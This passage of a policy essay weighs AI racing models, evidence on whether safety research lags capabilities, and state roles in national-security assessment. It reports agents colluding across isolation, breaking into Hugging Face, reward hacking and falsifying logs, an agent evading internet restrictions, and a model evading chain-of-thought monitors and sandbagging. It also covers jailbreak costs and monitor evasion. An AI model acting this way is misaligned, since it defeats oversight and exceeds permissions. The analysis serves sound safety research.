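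This conclusion assumes that when one developer waits, a rival takes the same risk instead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where developers can respond to each other. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race at full speed). A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. While the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

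Fudenberg and Koh boil the danger of racing down to a single number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, and permanent pacing from a level start is not.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, the firms can sustain pacing but not an unconditional race.

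In the middle range, a race is a failure of coordination, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. When the firms start level on the threshold, each one's future profits are worth 0.40 on the model's scale if both pace and about 0.34 if both race, so both prefer the first outcome. But if its rival keeps racing, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing immediately.

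Secrecy makes the better outcome harder to reach. If a company hides new models for some time before release, it can break a pacing arrangement and build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. When the risk is low, the firms can't sustain pacing at all, and when it is high enough, they can sustain it however long the delay. At levels of risk in between, they can sustain it only if the delay is short. Transparency helps here because the firms can respond to what they see. It is harmful in *Racing to the Precipice* because each firm chooses only once, so a firm that learns it is behind can use that information only to decide how much safety to give up.

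Knowing more about a rival can cause trouble even when firms can respond. In an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can't start again. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If both see immediately when the other has stopped, the race ends by a definite point. If they find out slowly, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. But faster detection can also tempt each firm to stop second, because it shortens the wait for proof that its rival has stopped. When firms also suspect that a rival might never stop, and trust is only moderate, somewhat better monitoring can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early, while much better monitoring can restore it.

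### The number of developers and the size of the effect

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, adds market structure to an older kind of model in which developers decide only once. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people across most kinds of intellectual work. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the paper shows that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more developers, more of it goes towards speed. This complicates the usual assumption in competition policy that more rivals are better for the public.

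Gan built a model to estimate this pressure. It follows competing labs from the first system that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab wipes out every lab's stake. Some of the key numbers are judgements that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: three labs, 18 months at full speed, and a 75% chance of catastrophe.

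The model depends on how much safety a lab demands in return for another month of delay, which Gan measures as a reduction in cumulative hazard. On this scale, a 75% chance of catastrophe is about 1.39. Labs acting together would accept a month's delay if it cut the hazard by 0.0025, the monthly discount rate. A lab acting alone in a field of three counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, so it demands a cut three times as large, 0.0075. Competition for the prize adds another 0.075, for a total of about 0.083. Racing labs therefore reject delays that would cut the hazard by up to 33 times as much as labs acting together would require.

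| Case in Gan's model | Share of computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 75% |
| Three labs, each counting all the hazard its research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 81% |
| One lab at 0.06%, its two rivals free to respond | 35% at each rival | 57% |

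The common rule lengthens the period from 18 months to 69. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if done first, but only 39% if the labs already count all the hazard from their own research. The average over the two orders is about 65%, but no single percentage is correct because the effects of the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other.

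Gan assumed that labs devote half their computing power to capability research and then set the strength of the contest to produce that figure, so these results do not estimate how hard real companies are racing. The large role of the contest partly reflects this choice. Its role also shrinks when the assumed danger is lower. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the average falls to 44%. Below about 12%, discounting and the uncounted hazard are enough to explain the assumed speed without any contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%, although an estimate for development at full speed should be higher than one that allows for slower development.

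The comparison between one lab acting alone and a rule that binds every lab is more useful, because companies face that choice. In Gan's model, a lab that almost stops capability research on its own achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that would result if every lab had to do the same. Its rivals slow down a little, from 50% to 35%. Gan also finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors could also read what they publish, which the model ignores.

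Both 2026 models explain why safety results might lag behind capabilities, but not why a developer would choose a small safety budget. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. Gan fixes safety research at 5% of computing power because serving customers earns nothing in his model, so a lab free to choose would move that computing power into safety. He also tests what happens if every lab must devote 25% of its computing power to safety. The risk falls from 75% to about 54%, but racing labs offset part of the benefit by raising their research share from 50% to 75%.

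Both papers also leave out losses to the public. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint profits, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care about a disaster only because it would end their own profits. Firms that gave some weight to the public's losses would slow down more readily.

### Why other industries do not race to the bottom

Drug companies also profit from being first, but they don't usually compete by skipping safety trials. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that in established industries, government regulation, industry standards, liability and customer pressure have made companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. Companies still race, but these pressures set a minimum level of safety, and companies can't gain much by falling below it.

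On this account, competition is dangerous where minimum safety standards are low. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of frontier models in 2025. Most such efforts were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. Voluntary plans are a weak minimum standard because a company can relax its own plan when a rival gets close.

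Askell and colleagues also doubted that being first in AI is worth as much as the race models assume. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and face clearer rules. In many industries, these advantages outweigh the leader's. AI development may also have no end point, in which case leading at any one moment is worth less and a company that falls behind can recover. Companies would still have a reason to hurry when the gap between them is small. Many people who run companies also care whether their products hurt anyone. Askell and colleagues treated developers as pure profit-seekers to analyse a bad case, and said they didn't find that description plausible.

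### What developers did in 2026

Leading developers have described a situation much like the one in the models. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. "I think so," he replied, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to get.

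A month later, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). *Racing to the Precipice* predicts something similar when capabilities are public, because the leader's level of safety then depends on the size of its lead. Anthropic's change is good evidence that competitive pressure affects commitments, even at a company with a reputation for caution. It is weaker evidence about conduct, because the old pledge might never have led to a pause.

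OpenAI's conduct that summer suggests the opposite. In July, AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models had breached three outside organisations during tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

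In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model that it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

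OpenAI made these pauses even though no rival had agreed to wait, which disproves the simplest version of the race premise, that a developer never gives up time for safety. But in these cases the developer bears an unusually large part of the harm. A model that breaks into another company's systems invites lawsuits and investigations. One that exceeds its instructions is a defective product, which businesses would hesitate to buy at any level of competition. The pauses show that a developer will delay its work for safety when the danger is visible and likely to harm the developer itself. They are much weaker evidence of whether it would do so for a measure that mostly protected strangers from a harm that had not yet happened.

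The calls to slow down are harder to interpret. In September, Amodei argued for "pacing the frontier", or slowing capabilities development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon expressed support, and that over 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging Washington to back international work on the tools a slowdown would need. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to only one of his three steps, admitting outside evaluators, without waiting for others. The other two steps, coordination within the industry and between countries, depended on other people.

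That is how a company would act if it were in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, preferring that everyone slow down but unwilling to go first. A market leader might also act that way if it wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors, as critics alleged. A company gives up little by endorsing a joint slowdown before anyone has agreed to one, so we can't tell from the statements alone which explanation is right.

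The first joint commitment to follow was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September. The voluntary agreement commits them to internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It did not test the companies' willingness to slow down. As Gan points out, it sets no penalties and does not cover how fast they develop new models, so each of them still gains as much as before from moving first.

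## Whether safety methods are keeping up, and whether money is the constraint

A result lag could arise even if every developer spent generously and nobody raced. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith between a developer's safety range, which is the highest level of capability it can develop or deploy safely, and its capability frontier, which is the highest level it has developed or deployed so far. Safety research raises the range, capability research raises the frontier, and there is a result lag if the frontier rises faster. While the range is still higher, the lag only reduces the developer's margin of safety, but once the frontier passes the range, the developer has a system it doesn't know how to make safe.

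### Measuring the gap

AI capabilities can be measured with test scores. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on tasks that a model would need to master to copy itself across the internet. By the summer of 2025, two models had exceeded 60%.

Safety is harder to measure because it is partly the absence of failures that nobody has seen yet. If a developer runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 by the usual 95% confidence standard. That would mean a million failures in a billion conversations. This limit holds only if the tests resemble real use, and attackers look for situations that the tests left out.

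In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) rose with models' general capability and with the computing power used to train them. A model could therefore score better without any new safety work, and its developer could present this as safety progress. Benchmarks like these would hide a lag in safety results.

Resistance to attack seems to be only weakly related to capability. UK AISI compared models' scores on a standard capability benchmark with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). This result is compatible with the 2024 finding, which concerned many benchmarks but not all. It suggests that robustness is worth tracking separately, since more capable models aren't necessarily more robust.

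Incident counts are not much better as a measure of safety. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites Stanford's AI Index for a rise in documented AI incidents from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. That 55% increase could reflect wider use of AI or more reporting of its failures, even if each use is as safe as before. Wray also notes that results on responsible-AI benchmarks remain sparse compared with results on capability benchmarks, so the public record would be lopsided even if the benchmarks were good.

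### Why safety may be the slower problem

Even with equal budgets, safety research could progress more slowly than capability research for several technical reasons.

It is hard to specify what a model should do. Developers train leading models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its work scores as a success. The score only approximates what the developer wants, and a model can sometimes raise it by tampering with the software that checks the work, which researchers call reward hacking. An imperfect score may be good enough for capability research, since a model that cheats on a few tasks can still learn to write excellent code, but the cheating is itself a problem that safety research needs to solve.

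Anthropic discarded three days of training for its Claude Mythos Preview model in February 2026 after finding unwanted behaviour, according to HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem*, which relays an Axios investigation. A later internal review flagged problems in more than 10% of the model's active training environments, including opportunities to cheat. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warn that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that developers can't yet count on any of the available fixes. Paul Christiano knows this kind of training well because he helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings.

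Tests also cover few of the situations a model will meet, and the model may notice that it is being tested. UK AISI found that models could sometimes tell a test from real use. Models could also do badly on purpose when told to, without automated monitors detecting it, though by late 2025 the institute had not detected any model doing this unprompted. Recognising a test matters more for safety tests than for capability tests. A model can't easily fake a skill it lacks, so a high capability score is informative, but a good safety result can't rule out that the model behaves well only when it detects a test.

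Safeguards that worked on an old model can also fail on a new one. For example, a developer may use a small model to monitor a larger one for forbidden conversations. If the larger model learns a language or code that the smaller one can't read, an attacker can use it to evade the monitor. UK AISI gives this as an example of how a more capable system may be easier to attack. One researcher told Axios that many existing protections could become useless once models are clever enough to fool their makers.

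These are reasons to expect a lag, and the events of 2026 offer some evidence on whether there is one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

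Investigators at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the trouble usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible because of flaws in the test. These agents looked for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some also worked out how to falsify the record of their own actions. The investigators found such falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they checked.

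In this incident, a group of agents engaged in reward hacking, and at least two protections failed: the isolation and the training that should have kept the agents to their assignments. This shows that safety methods fell short, but a single incident can't show that the gap is growing. The circumstances were also unusual, including impossible tasks and an internal model that OpenAI called highly persistent. Better isolation is partly a matter of ordinary computer security.

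Still, the incident fits the claim that safety research lags behind capabilities better than most incidents do. Models in late 2023 almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour, so they could hardly have organised a break-in lasting several days. Developers had known about reward hacking for years without fixing it, and it became far more dangerous as models became more capable.

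### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many leading models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Developers use other AI models to check it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September with its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and acknowledged in it that this monitoring had become harder. Astra had more control over what it wrote than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include evidence of misbehaviour. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

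OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that it had seen no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. It also reported that Astra was much better than Sol at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This counts against the claim that safety research lags, but the lower number of flags may be connected to the earlier findings about monitoring. If the flagging system relies partly on the model's written reasoning, a model that reveals less in that reasoning will get fewer flags even if it behaves no better.

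Astra also has an unusual design, the looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about rivals copying the technique and extending it until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. The problem is competitive as well as technical, because a developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable may lose some efficiency relative to rivals that don't.

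UK AISI provides evidence beyond one company's comparison of two models. In May 2026 it set out how it expected oversight of AI systems to erode, and it has since tracked, in its pre-release tests, the properties that make models possible to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated. AISI's accompanying blog post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), adds that this matters more because alignment is not solved. The British government's original claim lacked repeated measurements like these. AISI's measurements cover only a few months and one kind of protection, but they suggest that safety methods are lagging.

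### Safeguards that take longer to defeat

Protection against deliberate misuse has improved, at least in some areas. UK AISI's experts tested two leading models, released six months apart, for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of forbidden requests, in this case for biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes in the first model, using a publicly known weakness, but more than seven hours and a new attack in the second, about 40 times as much effort. The institute still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and it saw much less progress outside biology.

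More recently, UK AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of the newest version of ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Without an earlier time for the same kind of request, it's impossible to say whether that is an improvement.

In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models against combinations of more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques. It made 1,500 attacks on each model across five fields, including biological and nuclear weapons, and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. As *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports, the results were very uneven:

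| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | above $14,200 |

The attacks were basic, so a skilled attacker with a new idea may still break the two models that resisted them. The failures of the other two, Grok and Gemini, show that they were behind their competitors, but are little evidence that safety research is behind capabilities. FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard alongside the ranking, and according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), every defence in that standard was already used by other developers.

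GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two that held, was also among the models in OpenAI's July test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Stopping users from misusing a model is a different problem from stopping the model from misbehaving on its own, so there can be progress on one while the other is still causing trouble.

A fortyfold rise in the effort needed to break a safeguard can't be compared directly with the growth in capabilities, because the two figures have no common unit. UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. Seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for a curious teenager but a small one for a determined group, and what the group gains by breaking the safeguard becomes more dangerous as models improve.

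A safeguard also limits misuse only of the model that has it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can cheaply remove its training to refuse harmful requests, and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded. UK AISI put these open models four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. A good safeguard on a closed model may therefore delay misuse of a given capability by some months but not prevent it. The delay is useful if defenders use it to fix weaknesses.

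### Safety research by AI

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic. The study had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared their results. Each trial used about half an hour of training on one chip, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

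A separate program scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated the fraction of the possible improvement that the method had achieved: (new score − old score)/(1 − old score). A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would get 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is low if any one of them is low. Fractions of 0.64 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of about 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0.08. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced general abilities, and they kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents. They compared each model with its own earlier version, so a gain could not simply reflect a more capable model, which was the problem Ren and colleagues had found.

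For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The faults shrank but did not disappear. In two of the sycophancy runs, for instance, the agents achieved 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest. People had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

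In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The corrected version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This experiment comes closest to what developers hope to do, which is to have each model help make its successor safe. But Sonnet 5 worked towards the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

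The study's other limits bear on the lag. The agents could work only on faults that people already knew how to measure, and nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. The researchers also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a lucky score. Quick trials also suit only some problems. One chip can run 96 half-hour trials in 48 hours, but if a fault appears only after an agent has worked for three days, the same 96 trials would take more than nine months. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

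*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) raises a deeper objection to automating alignment research. Much of the research consists of vague tasks that have no benchmark and whose results people judge poorly. AI systems doing this research could produce work that convinced people and other AI systems but contained a critical mistake, even if they weren't trying to sabotage anything. The developer would then be confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't, which is more dangerous than knowing that the research had failed.

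The evidence suggests that safety methods are improving quickly for known problems that researchers can measure cheaply. The evidence of a lag is strongest for problems that researchers can't measure well, such as what a capable agent will do over several days or whether its written reasoning is a reliable guide to its behaviour. Those problems become more important as agents take on longer tasks.

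### What more money would buy

More money would help most with the problems that developers already know how to solve. UK AISI concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources a company puts into them. But a lack of money can't explain the weak results for Google's Gemini. The constraint there is how Google chooses to spend its money, and a grant to an outside laboratory would not change that.

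Work on problems without a known solution may be limited by a shortage of researchers. If the estimates given earlier are roughly right, funding is growing faster than the number of researchers. Funders can pay to train more of them, but gaining experience takes time. The 28 people whom Chen and colleagues recruited as experienced researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average.

AI agents that do research could ease this shortage. The agents in the study cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips they used for training, while the people were paid $150 an hour. But people still had to choose the faults, find or build the benchmarks, and check that the benchmarks measured what they were meant to. Automation may therefore shift the shortage to people who can do that work.

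Money doesn't necessarily buy access either. Anyone with enough chips could repeat most of the experiments by Chen and colleagues, because they used open models, but only Anthropic could provide the unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. According to Inc. Russia, UK AISI's leaders described a similar problem in a letter to the prime minister published on 30 November 2026. Companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some. Outsiders may therefore be studying older models, even if they have large budgets.

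The Hugging Face investigation shows how much outside investigators depend on the company. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report, though the investigators said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to analyse and had to leave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Money was not the constraint, since OpenAI gave them free use of its models, and they used about $400,000 worth. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, with deep access to the developer's systems.

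### Time with each generation of models

Time may be the hardest constraint to relax. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that racing doubles the speed of AI development. Each generation of models then stays at the frontier for half as long, so unless safety research also speeds up, researchers learn half as much about it before a more capable one replaces it. A larger budget lets more people work at once, but it can't always shorten an experiment that has to follow an agent for days, or speed up one that depends on another's result.

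Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing makes some safety research less useful even when it succeeds. Many researchers evaluate risks, but their warnings have little value if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves set out a serious reply, which is that slowing capabilities might slow safety research by just as much. Findings about weak models may not hold for strong ones, so some safety research can't begin until strong models exist. More capable models can also do safety research, as Anthropic's study suggests.

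Both sides can be partly right. How much safety researchers learn at each level of capability depends on how fast they work and how long they have before the next level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes safety research twice as fast but capability research three times as fast. Safety researchers would have a third of the time to study each generation of models, so they would learn only two-thirds as much about it as before. The reply therefore holds only if AI speeds up safety research at least as much as capability research. The need for strong models to study is also a better argument for reaching a given level and staying there for a while than for moving quickly to the next.

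Nobody has directly compared the rates of progress in AI safety and capabilities, but UK AISI's letter gives some reason for concern that safety won't keep up. Its leaders noted that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, and warned that AI research by AI could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and any mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. The institute's leaders said there was no reliable evidence that existing safety measures would control more powerful models. They also acknowledged that they didn't know when development would speed up or by how much, since shortages of computing power and training data, or AI's difficulty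 interpreting ambiguous results, might slow it.

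## What a national security assessment requires, and which parts only a state holds

Whether only governments can properly assess risks to national security, as Sunak claims, depends on what an assessor needs to know and whether anyone outside the state can know it. Even a large lag in safety research would not settle who should judge the dangers of a new model.

### Testing, judging and deciding

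The word "assessment" often covers three jobs: measuring what a model can do, estimating how much harm could follow, and deciding whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back. That decision requires weighing the possible harm against the benefits.

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called NSM-25, separated testing AI models for nuclear risks from deciding how to respond to those risks. In it, President Biden told the Department of Energy to test frontier models and report to the president at least once a year, with a summary of its findings and a recommendation on whether anything needed correcting.

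Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) argue for the same separation in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*. Their paper for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, is among the fullest statements of the state's role, and its four authors include Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. They think evaluators should consider a model's benefits as well as its dangers, but democratic government should decide how to weigh them.

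The claim that only governments can assess national security risks is weakest for testing, since anyone with the skill and access to a model can measure much of what it does. The claim is also weak for the decision to release a model, which developers make all the time. It is harder to settle for the step between these two, which is judging whether the test results amount to a national security risk.

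### Four kinds of information

A national security assessment combines four kinds of information: the model's capability, the threat (who would use the model and what they already have), the targets' vulnerability, and the consequences of a successful attack.

Suppose, with invented figures, that tests show a model raises an attacker's chance of taking over a water company's control system from 2% to 10% per attempt. If attackers make one attempt a year and each success costs $5m to repair, the model adds 0.08 successful attacks and $0.4m of expected harm a year. If they make 50 attempts a year and each success costs $500m, it adds four successful attacks and $2bn of expected harm. The expected harm is 5,000 times larger in the second case, although the test result is the same. If the attackers already have other tools that give them a 10% chance, the model adds no expected harm in either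 case.

Developers usually know the most about their models' capabilities, because they can run versions without safeguards and train the models further to see how much more they could do. Others need the developer's permission to do this, unless the developer has published the weights.

Intelligence agencies and the police are the natural source of information about threats, because they can intercept messages and recruit informants. But companies have some of this information too. Zelikow and colleagues mention Google's Threat Analysis Group, which publishes frequent reports on new threats and who seems to be behind them. A developer that runs its own model can also see how people try to misuse it. If the model is open, people can run their own copies where the developer can't see what they do, so the state's sources become more important.

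The owner of a target usually knows the most about its vulnerabilities. A power company knows its own control systems better than a ministry does, and the armed forces know the weaknesses of military networks. Information about consequences is often the most public. Epidemiologists outside government can estimate how a disease would spread, and engineers can estimate how long a city would be without power.

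No single body normally holds all four kinds of information. The state's clearest advantage is its knowledge of threats. Private assessors may not know what information they lack, which is their clearest disadvantage.

### Whether only the state has the knowledge

"Only governments can" might mean that only they have the knowledge, that only they are impartial, or that only they have the authority. The British government relied mainly on knowledge when it wrote of "very sensitive knowledge" in 2023. Its argument needs three premises:

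1. Some assessments depend on classified facts.
2. Nobody outside government can hold those facts.
3. An assessment made without them fails.

Zelikow and colleagues point out that companies lack threat intelligence and other classified information that governments may have. They also think a hostile state might use its own military or police data to train a model quite unlike any commercial one. Tests of ChatGPT or Claude would be a poor guide to what such a model could do. They argue that to find out, someone will probably have to build models designed to do terrible harm, under heavy security, and that no company has a commercial reason to do so. That work would also help intelligence agencies learn what signs to look for when another country attempts it.

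The second premise is false as it stands. Contractors operate nearly all of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, including the three that design nuclear weapons, and many of their employees work with nuclear secrets every day. AI companies are also involved in classified work. By February 2026, Claude was in use across the US government's classified networks and at national nuclear laboratories, as Euronews (2026) reported. OpenAI said that "cleared OpenAI personnel are in the loop" under its own agreement with the Pentagon, according to mitú's *The United States government is mad that Anthropic won't let them*.

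Governments can also choose to share more. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies to protect leading AI systems. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff and running joint exercises to attack AI systems.

But everyone outside government who lawfully holds such secrets does so with the state's permission. Officials grant and withdraw clearances, and they decide what cleared people may see and publish. A cleared contractor can therefore make the assessment, but can't easily make it independently of the government or show the public the reasons for it. It is more accurate to say that a fully informed assessment requires the state's consent than that only a state can make one.

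Whether an assessment fails without classified facts, as the third premise requires, depends partly on the test results. If a model is useless at every step of an attack, an assessor who knows nothing about the attackers can still conclude that it adds little risk. If it can take a beginner through the whole attack, the assessor doesn't need to identify a particular group to advise against releasing it. Secret intelligence matters most between these extremes, when a model gives real but limited help. For example, a model that is good at only one difficult step in making a weapon is far more dangerous if a group has already mastered the other steps and is stuck on that one.

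Zelikow and colleagues accept the premise about classified facts without concluding that governments should do everything. In December 2024, they thought governments lacked the technical teams and equipment for the most demanding threat evaluations. They saw no prospect of public institutions matching private companies' money, staff and know-how in the foreseeable future, so they thought companies working with governments would have to do most of the work. But they propose that the US government be "formally responsible for authoritatively evaluating" what the worst people and governments could do with the most advanced models, and what could happen if people lost control of one.

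An evaluation is authoritative in this sense if the government stands behind it, whoever ran the tests. Zelikow and colleagues think it might be wasteful for government institutes to repeat companies' expensive evaluations. But the institutes must be able to rigorously judge the quality of those evaluations, reach their own conclusions and explain them to the public. This is a good argument that a state needs its own experts, which is a much weaker claim than that only a state can do the assessment.

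### One model and four dangers

How much the state's knowledge matters varies a great deal with the danger. Suppose a developer has just finished a new model and wants to know whether it could help people build nuclear or biological weapons or attack computer networks, and whether it might escape its operators' control. NSM-25 gave different agencies the job of testing for each danger:

| Danger | What people without clearances can assess | What may require state secrets | Who would test under NSM-25 |
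|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Knowledge of published physics; refusal of obvious requests | Whether an answer about weapon design is correct; who is seeking nuclear material | Energy Department, with classified and unclassified tests |
| Biological weapons | Much of the relevant science and laboratory skill | Which groups are trying, and where they are stuck | Commerce Department for unclassified tests; several agencies to plan classified ones |
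| Cyber attack | Ability to find and exploit flaws in ordinary software | Attackers' plans and secret tools; flaws in military networks | Commerce Department for unclassified tests; National Security Agency for classified ones |
| Loss of control | Whether the model deceives people, resists correction or evades monitoring | Little about the model itself | Commerce Department, with unclassified tests |

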